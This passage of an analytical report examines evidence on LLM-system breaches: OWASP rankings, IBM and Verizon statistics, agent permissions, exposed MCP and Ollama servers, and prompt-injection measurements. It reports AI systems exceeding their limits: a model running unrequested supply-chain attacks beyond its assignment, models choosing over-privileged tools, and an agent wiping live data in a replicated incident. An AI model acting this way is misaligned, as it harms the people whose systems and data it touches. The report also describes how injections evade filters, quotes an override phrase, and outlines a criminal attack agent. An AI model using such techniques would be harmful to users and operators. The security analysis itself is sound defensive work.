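OWASP had always based its list on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition it added the incident records, using classifiers to sort the 6,639 that contained enough detail. The vote still carries 75% of the weight and the records 25%. The project's leaders argued that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). This weighting seems sensible given how little anyone knows about the records, but it means the ranking mostly measures what practitioners worry about.

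Sensitive information disclosure is a leading risk in both the vote and the incident records, and both moved excessive agency up the list. The two rankings differ most on misinformation, meaning wrong output that a person or program relies on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the records, so it rose from ninth to seventh on the list. By contrast, prompt injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents.

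Prompt injection would not have stayed first if OWASP had ranked risks by a weighted average of their positions. It came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure was apparently second on both, for an average of 2. OWASP presumably combined scores instead, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes prompt injection's first place mainly to OWASP's belief that the incident count understates the risk.

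A ranking also can't show whether breaches are increasing. If every risk on the list doubled, the order would stay the same. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth this year. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that this was because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer.

### Why so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts and calls this the "defense effect". The effect must be real to some extent, since the defences that EchoLeak's discoverers got past would probably have stopped less skilled attackers.

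Still, some evidence does not fit this explanation well. If strong defences were the main reason, weakly defended routes should have many victims. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, but it mentions no victims. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. He may think that filters and narrow permissions around the model make up for this, but then it is odd that practitioners also rank excessive agency, the risk of overly broad permissions, third.

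The defence effect also does little to explain a shortage of recorded flaws. A vulnerability database can list a flaw as soon as somebody reports it, even if every company that uses the product blocks every attack. If most of OWASP's records came from such databases, good defence can't fully explain why so few of them concern prompt injection. Part of the reason may be that vendors don't always treat an injection as a flaw in their product. OpenAI, for example, closed a researcher's report as out of scope.

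The count could also be low because breaches go undetected, which would be much more worrying. Few companies have searched their assistants' logs the way Anthropic went back through its evaluations, so they could easily have missed a theft that looked like ordinary work.

Injections could also be in the records under other names. If an injected email makes the assistant leak the price list, a classifier might reasonably file the case under sensitive information disclosure. If the email makes it delete a folder, the case might go under excessive agency. Both risks rank high in OWASP's incident data, which fits this explanation, although they would probably rank high even without these cases. One record can also fit several risks. Kumar and colleagues sorted 451 of their records by OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, and needed an average of 2.14 labels per record. If OWASP gave each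 of its own records only one label, its count of injections would have missed many that led to something else.

The most mundane explanation is that criminals rarely use prompt injection because stolen passwords and tokens are easier to use. The public cases fit this well, but they could also look this way because prompt injection is poorly detected.

OWASP's sources may push misinformation toward the top of its incident data and less noticeable risks further down. A harm database that depends on press reports will contain many wrong answers from chatbots, because they are easy to notice and make good stories. The resulting order would not measure how well companies defend themselves.

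OWASP takes the high count of misinformation incidents as evidence that practitioners have underrated the danger, and the low count of prompt injection incidents as evidence that their defences are working. Both readings could be right. But if a low count is always taken as a sign of good defence, incident counts could never show that practitioners worry too much about prompt injection.

A random sample of companies could help to separate these explanations by searching a year of their assistants' logs for injected instructions. Many blocked attempts would support OWASP, many successful ones would point to poor detection or mislabelling, and very few of either would suggest that criminals mostly use other methods. Until somebody does this, a low number of attacks and unsuitable sources seem at least as likely as strong defence to explain most of the gap.

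## What surveys and breach statistics show

Surveys can pick up breaches that no catalogue records, because a company that keeps a breach out of the news may still describe it to a researcher who promises confidentiality. IBM publishes one such survey each year, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducts. The share of surveyed organisations that reported a breach of their AI models or applications rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. A rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach of some kind, and the questions may have changed between the two years.

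### Who IBM and Ponemon ask

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included executives and security staff. The next survey, which IBM (2026) announced in July, covers 602 organisations with breaches in the following twelve months. Ponemon recruits a new group of organisations each year instead of following the same ones, and matches it to earlier groups by industry, size and location. Both surveys ended before the LiteLLM compromises and the break-in at Hugging Face.

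IBM counts an event as a breach if it "potentially put at risk" confidential records, a much looser standard than Verizon's requirement of confirmed disclosure. IBM also leaves out very small and very large breaches. Its 2026 survey covered breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). A theft of the 64 million records accessible at McHire would have been more than 500 times the upper limit. Because the survey excludes the few enormous breaches that account for most of the records lost, its averages would hardly change if the worst breaches became ten times worse.

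IBM acknowledges other weaknesses in the survey. Ponemon chose whom to approach by judgement rather than at random, so margins of error don't strictly apply. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and it didn't test whether those that declined to take part were different. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full 2026 report, adds that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the survey's findings favour.

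### The rise from 13% to 21%

In the 2025 survey, 13% of organisations (about 78) reported a security incident affecting an AI model or application that led to a breach. IBM gives the 2026 share as "more than 20%". Emerging Europe and a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), both put it at 21% (about 126 organisations). The category covers all kinds of AI, so some of these breaches may not have involved a language model.

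If both groups were random samples, a standard test could show whether the rise was larger than chance would produce. Taking the 2026 share as a cautious 20%:

pooled share *p* = (0.13 × 600 + 0.20 × 602) / 1,202 ≈ 0.165

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/600 + 1/602)] ≈ 0.021

difference ÷ standard error = 0.07 / 0.021 ≈ 3.3

If nothing had changed, a gap of 3.3 standard errors would turn up about once in a thousand comparisons. With the 21% figure, the gap is 3.7 standard errors. The gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but because the samples weren't random, the test can't show that AI breaches rose among companies in general.

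A change in the survey could still have produced much of the rise. The 2025 report listed five types of AI incident: supply-chain compromise, prompt injection and three technical attacks on models. In 2026 the two most common types, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads and compromises of applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Cloud misconfiguration was not on the 2025 list, so a company that had left a database open might have called this an ordinary cloud problem in 2025 but an AI incident in 2026.

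About 34 organisations reported a cloud misconfiguration in 2026. If none of them would have reported an AI breach without that option in the survey, the number reporting one would fall to 92, or 15% of the sample. The difference from 2025 would then be only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. This assumption is extreme, because organisations could choose several types and some of the 34 probably also had another kind of AI incident.

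In 2025 another 8% of organisations were unsure whether their breach involved an AI incident. Adding them to the 13% gives 21%, the same as the 2026 figure. Probably not all of them had suffered an AI incident, but if companies became better at recognising such incidents, the reported share would have risen even without more breaches.

### Why 21% is not a rate for all companies

The headline of IBM's press release (2025) gives the 13% as a share "of organizations", without mentioning that all of them had been breached. A reader could easily conclude that one in eight of all companies had suffered an AI breach. To get a rate for all companies, we would have to multiply IBM's share by the proportion of companies that suffer any breach in a year. If that proportion were one in ten, 21% would become about 2%, and if it were one in three, 7%. We can't get the proportion from IBM's survey because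 it includes only companies that were breached.

The share of breaches that involve AI can also rise while the number of such breaches falls. Suppose 5,000 companies suffer a breach one year, and 650 of the breaches (13%) involve AI. The next year, better backups and passwords cut the total to 3,000, of which 630 (21%) involve AI. The share rose by eight percentage points even though there were 20 fewer AI breaches. If breaches that don't involve AI had multiplied instead, AI breaches could have risen steeply while their share stayed flat.

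Some of the reported breaches may also have been near misses. IBM stated in 2025 that 60% of AI-related incidents led to compromised data. That figure is probably the sum of two in the full report, the 31% of affected organisations that reported unauthorised access to sensitive data and the 29% that reported a loss of data integrity. But an organisation could choose both, so the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. That is 24 to 47 organisations, or 4% to 8% of the whole sample instead of 13%.

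### What the companies think went wrong

Prompt injection played a part in 17% of the AI incidents in the 2025 survey, which is about 13 organisations. This number is small, but it is striking given how few injections with known victims are on the public record. Companies may be telling Ponemon about attacks that they never disclosed. There is also some reason to suspect that they are using the term loosely. Even more organisations, 24%, reported model inversion, in which an attacker questions a model until its answers reveal its training data. If a chatbot gives out a customer's address, its owner may find it hard to tell whether the model had memorised the address, which would be model inversion, or had looked it up in a connected database.

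The leading causes in 2026 are easier to believe because they match the documented cases. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than from flaws in a particular model. The thefts through Drift and LiteLLM fit that description. But the two leading causes together account for at most 54% of the affected organisations, and less if some reported both.

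IBM gives much more prominence to missing access controls, such as limits on which employees can use an AI system. Of the organisations with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper controls in 2025 and 92% in 2026. That fall could be chance, because so few organisations were involved. More importantly, both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common such controls are in other organisations. If 95% of all companies lacked them, a figure of 92% among breached companies would not suggest that missing controls make a breach more likely.

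Emerging Europe reports the missing figure for 2026: 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. This allows a rough comparison:

| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | about 241 | about 10 | 4% |
| No such controls | about 361 | about 116 | 32% |

On these numbers, organisations without controls were almost eight times as likely to report an AI breach. The true effect is probably smaller. A manager whose AI system has just been breached is unlikely to describe its controls as proper, whatever they were, and the two questions may have set different standards. But some organisations without controls presumably had no AI system to protect, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Still, the comparison gives some support to the view that companies can lower their risk with ordinary security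 work.

### Does a breach of an AI system cost more?

In 2025, breaches that involved an attack on an organisation's AI apparently cost about as much as breaches in general, with an average of $4.46 million against $4.44 million for all breaches. Ponemon calculates these figures by adding up the costs of detection, notification, response and lost business. Interviewees mark their estimates on a number line rather than supplying figures from their accounts, and some of the largest costs, such as business lost when customers don't return, are hard to measure.

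The 2026 averages vary more by type of incident. Emerging Europe gives six of them, which compare with the overall average of $4.99 million as follows:

| Type of AI incident | Average cost | Compared with all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million | 22% higher |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million | 18% higher |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million | 5% higher |
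| Malicious models | $4.94 million | 1% lower |
| Model evasion (input that makes a model misjudge) | $4.72 million | 5% lower |
| Compromised applications, APIs or plug-ins | $4.37 million | 12% lower |

The two most expensive types received most of the attention, but the compromise of connected software, one of the two most common types, cost the least of the six. These figures therefore don't show that a company that fears a breach through its vendor, like the wholesaler, would pay more because the vendor's product contains a language model.

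The estimates for individual types also rest on very few organisations. If prompt injection made up the same share of AI incidents in 2026 as in 2025, its $5.89 million average comes from about 21 organisations. If the costs of individual breaches have a standard deviation of $3 million, that average would have a standard error of about $650,000, and the $900,000 gap between prompt injection and all breaches would be only 1.4 standard errors.

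The organisations' locations could produce the same gap. An American breach cost an average of $11.5 million in 2026. If American organisations made up 11% of the sample, as they did in 2025, the average elsewhere was about $4.2 million. A typical group of 21 would include two American organisations, but a group with five would average about $5.9 million even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost of a breach.

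The overall average cost of a breach is weak evidence that breaches are becoming more severe. It rose by 12% in 2026 to a record, but it had fallen by 9% the year before, so it was only 2% above its 2024 level of $4.88 million. Since 2018, when it was $3.86 million, it has grown by about 3% a year before adjusting for inflation. Security Management reported in its headline that the average had reached $6 million, but that is roughly the average for only those malicious attacks in which the attacker used AI.

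The largest change in the survey was in shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. The share of organisations reporting a security incident involving these tools rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. The average cost of such breaches rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million, and the gap between that figure and the average for all breaches grew from about $190,000 to $400,000. Regular audits for unapproved AI became less common, falling from 34% to 29% according to Emerging Europe, so better detection isn't an obvious explanation for the increase in reported incidents.

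The meaning of the 43% is less clear. IBM described the 2025 figure in one place as breaches due to shadow AI and in another as security incidents involving it, which could include an employee's upload that did no known harm. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, not of organisations. IBM also reported in 2025 that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations that used a lot of shadow AI than at those that used little or none. However, heavy users may well have been larger or less carefully run in other ways, and either could make their breaches more expensive.

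### What Verizon's breach records add

Verizon works from case records instead of interviews. Nearly a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supply the records, which Verizon sorts into common categories. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. That is the most it has ever analysed, but Verizon had also recruited more contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, so the higher total can't show that breaches became more common.

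Verizon has no AI-specific pattern for classifying incidents, so its records don't give a count of breached LLM systems, but they do show more supplier involvement. A third party played a part in 48% of the breaches it recorded, up from 30% the year before. That figure covers flaws and back doors in suppliers' software, thefts of data that suppliers were storing, and break-ins through a supplier's connection to its customer. Verizon cites Drift as an example of a breach that combined the last two.

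This rise fits the argument that shared suppliers spread breaches, but part of it may come from how Verizon counts. Verizon classes most attacks through a software flaw as third-party cases because somebody else wrote the software, and such attacks also became more common. Bulk data on extortion campaigns could have raised the share further, since one attack on a supplier can produce hundreds of victims. If Verizon counted each of the 700 or so organisations affected by the Drift campaign separately, that campaign would make up about 3% of its breaches.

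Verizon also found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. For a company that connects an assistant to its mail through a vendor, that delay is probably more worrying than the 48%, because the vendor's permissions determine what an attacker can reach.

Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without company approval, was the third most common non-malicious insider action in 2025 in Verizon's records from software that flags violations of company policy. Its share had quadrupled in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, followed by images and structured data such as tables. They uploaded research or technical documents in 3.2% of the policy violations.

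The sample for this analysis contained 858,440 events in which employees sent data to AI tools. If each event counted as a breach, they would outnumber all of Verizon's confirmed breaches by almost forty to one. Verizon doesn't count them as breaches, but the Dutch data protection authority might count some of them if they contained personal data. Shadow AI could therefore sharply increase the number of breaches or leave it unchanged, depending on the definition of a breach.

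### Unapproved AI or all AI?

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that 45% of employees were regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. The 45% therefore includes people who use an assistant that their employer bought for them. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly states that employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, and Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) repeats the mistake. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) quotes the report's wording correctly.

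Unapproved use probably grew a great deal. Verizon found that 67% of those who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, slightly less than the year before. If the same was true of regular users, about 30% of employees regularly used AI through such accounts, up from a little over 10%. This is only a rough measure of unapproved use, because some employers may allow private accounts. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes both the 45% and the 67% to browser records from one security vendor, Keep Aware. If that is right, the figures describe Keep Aware's customers and may not hold for other companies.

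IBM's increase, even if entirely real, is compatible with AI becoming safer per user. If regular use of AI tripled while the share of breached organisations reporting an AI breach rose by a factor of 1.6, AI breaches per regular user may have fallen by almost half, assuming the total number of breached organisations stayed level. This calculation combines two very different samples, and the number of employees who use chatbots is a poor measure of how many AI applications a company runs.

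### How software flaws became a figure about AI

Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. This figure includes breaches with or without AI but excludes those caused by employees' errors or misuse. In its press release, however, Verizon said that 31% of all breaches start this way "in an AI world". Hackread turned this into a headline claiming that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT used a similar title. Verizon's breach records don't support that claim.

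Another figure in Verizon's report does concern AI and software flaws. Using data from Anthropic, Verizon examined 793 malicious users of Anthropic's models. Of the methods for breaking into a system that these users sought help with, 32% involved exploiting flaws and 44% involved phishing. These are shares of requests for help, many of which may never have led to a breach. Phishing's share of actual breaches has barely changed in recent years, even though attackers ask for help with it more than with any other method of breaking in.

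IBM's figures on AI-enabled attacks can be misread in a similar way, because they depend heavily on the denominator. In 2025, IBM reported that attackers had used AI in 16% of breaches. In 2026, it reported that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled and called this an increase of 56%. Only 51% of the breaches in the 2025 survey were malicious, and the rest came from human error or IT failures. If the 16% was a share of all breaches, as the 2025 report describes it, then attackers used AI in 31% of malicious breaches that year, and the share fell to about 25% in 2026.

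## Measured growth in use, access, flaws and attack attempts

Researchers can measure some inputs of the breach model without relying on companies to disclose breaches. The share of large companies that use agents widely grew by about half in a year, and agents are getting more tools that let them change data as well as read it. Recorded flaws in AI software rose by about a third in 2025. Researchers know much less about how often criminals attack each system and how often those attacks succeed.

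### How many companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Of those at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents beyond experiments and pilot projects in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, which would include the wholesaler, the share stayed at 22%.

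The US Census Bureau asks firms more broadly whether they use AI at all. The share that did rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, the share would grow by about 35% in a year. Neither survey counts systems. A company that goes from one agent to 500 may be in McKinsey's 40% both before and after, so *N* could easily have grown faster than either share. Verizon found that regular use of AI on company devices tripled in a year, which also suggests faster growth, although that figure covers chatbots as well as agents.

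Figures for *u*, the number of tasks each system carries out, are harder to find. AI companies could count tasks from their own logs, but there seems to be no public series. This is a serious gap for predicting accidents, since their number grows with *u*.

### What agents are allowed to do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives probably the best evidence on how agents' access has changed. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. He estimated how much people used each kind from download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools, such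 as those that let an agent operate a browser or computer.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, as with LiteLLM, and an agent may never call a downloaded tool. MCP launched only in November 2024, so the 27% is probably based on a small number of early tools. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figures reflect coding agents much more than email assistants. Still, a shift this large is hard to explain by noise alone, and it raises the damage an agent could do by accident or on an attacker's instructions.

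Permission audits suggest that companies routinely grant more access than a job needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that build and test code. These were mostly ordinary accounts and scripts, but an agent given an existing account inherits any excess permissions. Agents may also choose more access than they need. Across 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 models picked a tool with more privileges than the task required in over 30% of cases.

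A single approval can also grant more access than the user realises. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that OX Security tested this on Anthropic's coding agent with an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of the kind that usually holds passwords and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. OX Security also checked 5,095 web hostnames from public lists of MCP servers. About 100 no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale, so a criminal could buy one and impersonate the old server.

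All of these except Stein's are snapshots, so they can't show whether permissions have become broader. The most useful figures for estimating *s* would be how many access tokens agents hold and how much data each one gives access to, but nobody seems to have published them.

### Recorded flaws in AI software

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company TrendAI searched 330,239 CVEs for flaws that affect AI systems. They used a keyword filter and then a language model to classify the entries. The growth rates and the last column below are calculated from their counts.

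| Year | All CVEs | Growth | AI-related CVEs | Growth | Share of AI-related CVEs rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29,357 | 11% | 692 | 22% | 27% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 39% | 1,583 | 129% | 31% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 18% | 2,130 | 35% | 30% |

AI-related CVEs grew about twice as fast as all CVEs in 2025, reaching 2,130. At the overall growth rate, there would have been about 1,870. Their growth still slowed, from 129% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and the yearly increase fell from 891 to 547. TrendAI calls 2025 a year of "sustained acceleration", but that description fits only AI's share of all CVEs, and even that share rose by less than in 2024.

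TrendAI also reports that nearly half of the AI flaws from 2018 to 2025 that have a severity score are rated high or critical. That figure leaves out the 46% of flaws that have no score. The share of all AI-related flaws rated high or critical barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so there is little sign that the typical flaw is getting worse.

The total is a poor measure of flaws in LLM systems, because just over half of the flaws since 2018 are in graphics chips, their drivers and other hardware. The number of flaws in LLM tools and applications grew much faster than the total, from 419 in 2024 to 756 in 2025, and the number in agents rose from 74 to 263. MCP servers had none in 2024 and 95 in 2025, as expected for a standard that had only just appeared.

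A higher count can also result from more people looking for flaws. The AI total almost tripled in 2021 because Google audited TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library. The audit raised the count but made users who installed the fixes safer. In 2025, Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest with prizes, added its first category for AI infrastructure, and TrendAI expects this to bring in many more reports.

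TrendAI does not report how many of the 2,130 flaws attackers exploited. The closest evidence is from the Agent Incident Registry, where 1% of disclosed flaws involved realised harm. That is probably too low as a general rate, because if criminals found a flaw first, the registry would list it as an attack. But it does suggest that 35% more flaws does not necessarily mean 35% more breaches.

### Servers open to the internet

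Censys scans the internet for software that anyone can reach. It found AI-related software at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The largest group, with 113,926 hosts, runs n8n, a program that connects agents to other services and stores the credentials for those services. Of the n8n servers that reveal their version, 76% run a version in the range affected by at least one critical flaw.

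Much of the 63% increase may come from one new product. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, first included a control panel on 5 January 2026. By 7 April, Censys could see 85,478 of these panels. If they are part of Censys' total and were still online in July, they would account for about four-fifths of the increase. That would still be a rise in exposure, but it wouldn't mean existing AI users had become more careless.

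Counts by different companies are much harder to compare. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. It doesn't ask for a login, and it is reachable only from the same computer unless the owner changes the settings. Five counts of Ollama servers that owners had opened to the internet gave very different results:

- In September 2025 the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 with a query in the search engine Shodan.
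- insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, ran the same query in April 2026 and found over 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama.
- Censys' *Ollama Drama* arrived at about 10,600 after removing hosts that looked like honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.
- TrendAI confirmed over 113,000 between September and December 2025, counting servers that appeared at any time in those months.
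- The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

The differences between these counts are not trends, even though the first two suggest a 22-fold rise in seven months and the last two a 93% fall in a year. Only repeated scans by the same method, such as those behind Censys' total, can show growth, and even those may get better at recognising a product between scans.

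A scan can show that a server requires no login, but usually not that it holds sensitive data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (41%) offered their tools without any login. In a random sample of these open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query over 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The 41% figure therefore overstates the danger, although a handful of such databases could do considerable harm.

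In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 public MCP servers for flaws and found 68 worth reporting. He also found that 42% of the servers he had confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. He attributes this to developers who rush out new servers without a security review, but the disappearances fit equally well with short-lived experiments that nobody relied on.

Figures on missing logins also depend on which kind of login the researcher looks for. Padilla reports that 92% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access to an account. But 29% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study used a fixed key or token instead, so a server without OAuth isn't necessarily open. According to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints and reported that only 2% had an HTTP authentication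 gate, but some of the others may have had their own login pages.

Rapid7's scan comes closer to counting breaches, because it looked for traces that outsiders had left. When an outsider loads a model onto an Ollama server, the model's name appears in the server's list of models. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 55%. The lists on 3,091 of them contained odd markers, some of which included the server's own internet address. This suggests that an automated program had tagged the servers.

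Adding a model to somebody else's server changes it without authorisation, so these are probably breaches. If so, one scan found 4,209 of them, more than eight times the number of records in the Agent Incident Registry. Most probably did little damage, perhaps using some of the owner's computing time. Some of the servers may have been honeypots, and a few automated campaigns could have left most of the markers. Kumar and colleagues would count each campaign once, which might reduce the total to a few dozen or fewer.

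### Attack attempts

The security company Symantec set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026). Most requests came from people or programs checking which models were available, trying stolen keys or looking for configuration files.

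In one much more ambitious request, the senders gave the honeypot the complete instructions for an attack agent they had built to run on other people's models. The agent was to scan for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. As in other LLMjacking, the victim would pay the bill, and the criminals would also avoid having their own accounts banned.

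The figure of 127,000 is not necessarily alarming next to the 50 attacks a year on the invented wholesaler's assistant, because *a* and *p* depend on what counts as an attempt. Counting every probe instead of only serious attacks makes *a* much larger and *p* much smaller, but it doesn't change the number of breaches, which depends on *a* × *p*. A company that reports a tenfold rise in blocked probes may just have been scanned by a tool that sends more of them.

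Two studies have looked for prompt injections on public web pages. In April 2026, Google reported the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI systems stay off the site. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

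In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were attempts to extract data, nine targeting the system prompt and four targeting secrets. Several thousand were defensive, such as instructions not to copy personal information, and the largest group consisted mostly of instructions to produce nonsense.

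This is good evidence that data theft by web page was rare in late 2025, but weaker evidence about the attack on the wholesaler, which arrived by email and would never appear in a web archive. Both studies also searched for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they probably found the clumsiest attacks most easily. The researchers behind EchoLeak avoided such wording to get past Microsoft's filter, and a competent criminal would presumably do the same.

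There are signs that criminals want to improve their attacks. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that they were developing injection tools aimed at agents, though this doesn't show that the tools had been used in attacks. Google also expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them.

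One experiment measured a rate of misuse with a known denominator, which is very rare in this field. Some companies send their requests through intermediaries that pass each one to the cheapest AI provider. Between July and November 2026, the researcher HD Moore sent about two million unique decoy credentials through such intermediaries, hidden in ordinary-looking requests, according to Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*. Somebody misused them in three cases, or about 1.5 per million. At that rate, a company that let 1,000 passwords a day slip into its requests could expect one misuse roughly every two years. The rate of theft may be higher, since a thief might recognise a decoy or save it for later.

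### Better tools for attackers and defenders

Models are also becoming better at hacking. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Criminals can't easily get a model with its filters off, but the result matters for accidents as well as crime, because a more capable agent can get further when it exceeds its assignment.

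Developers can also use these models to find flaws before release, and they have advantages that an outside attacker lacks. They can give the model the source code and run it against a copy of the system as often as they like, without having to hide. When a developer fixes a flaw for all customers, no attacker can use it against them, so wide use of such tools might lower *p* more than it raises *a*.

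A fix protects only those who install it. Censys tracked Jenkins, a common tool for building software, and found that 5% to 9% of exposed servers upgraded each month, a rate that changed little when new flaws were announced. At that pace, half of them would take seven to fourteen months to upgrade. Owners of Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded even more slowly until criminals began exploiting it. Most of the servers that stayed online then moved to a newer version within weeks or months. If attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack within days, faster discovery of flaws could help them more than it helps owners who upgrade once a year. Services that the vendor runs itself don't have this problem. Microsoft, for example, fixed EchoLeak on its own servers.

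### Known, guessed and missing inputs

| Input | Best available measurement | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use, *N* | Large companies scaling agents: up from 27% to 40% in a year | Roughly, for companies but not for systems |
| Attempts per system, *a* | One honeypot's log; malicious web pages up 32% in three months | A guess |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, *p* | None from a representative group of companies | Missing |
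| Tasks per system, *u* | None public | Missing |
| Chance that a task causes a breach, *q* | Only developers' own tests, under unusual conditions | Missing |
| Damage per breach, *s* | Action tools up from 27% to 65% of use; audits of excess permissions | A guess, based on what agents could reach |

CVEs and open servers aren't in the table because they affect several inputs at once. A new flaw may raise *p* until the owner installs the fix, and an open server is likely to attract more attempts.

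The forecast is very uncertain even with an estimate for *N*, the best-known input. If *N* grew by 48%, in line with McKinsey's figure for large companies, and attempts per system stayed level, *p* would have to fall by about a third to keep the number of breaches by attackers from rising. If attempts per system also tripled in a year, in line with Google's count of malicious pages, *p* would have to fall by 78%. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth, or whether *p* has fallen at all outside the laboratory.

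## What controlled experiments show

Nobody files incident reports on the many similar sessions in which nothing went wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide how often an agent faces the same task or attack, so they can divide the failures by the attempts. This directly measures *p*, the chance that an attack works, and *q*, the chance that an ordinary task causes a breach, at least in the settings the researchers built. They can also change one detail and rerun the experiment, which is impossible with a real incident.

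### Rebuilding incidents with one thing removed

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University applied this method to incidents reported in the news. Their system, ROGUE-AI, collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's account. They corrected 76 of the records, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. From the 199 incidents that met their criteria, they built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication is an offline copy of the situation with invented data, in which a current model is given the task from the start.

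In the Replit replication, a user reports a broken search in a demonstration app, under a ban on changes like the one in the original case. The project's tests rebuild a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 rows of live data. In the control, the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. The gap between the two versions measures what the shared database does:

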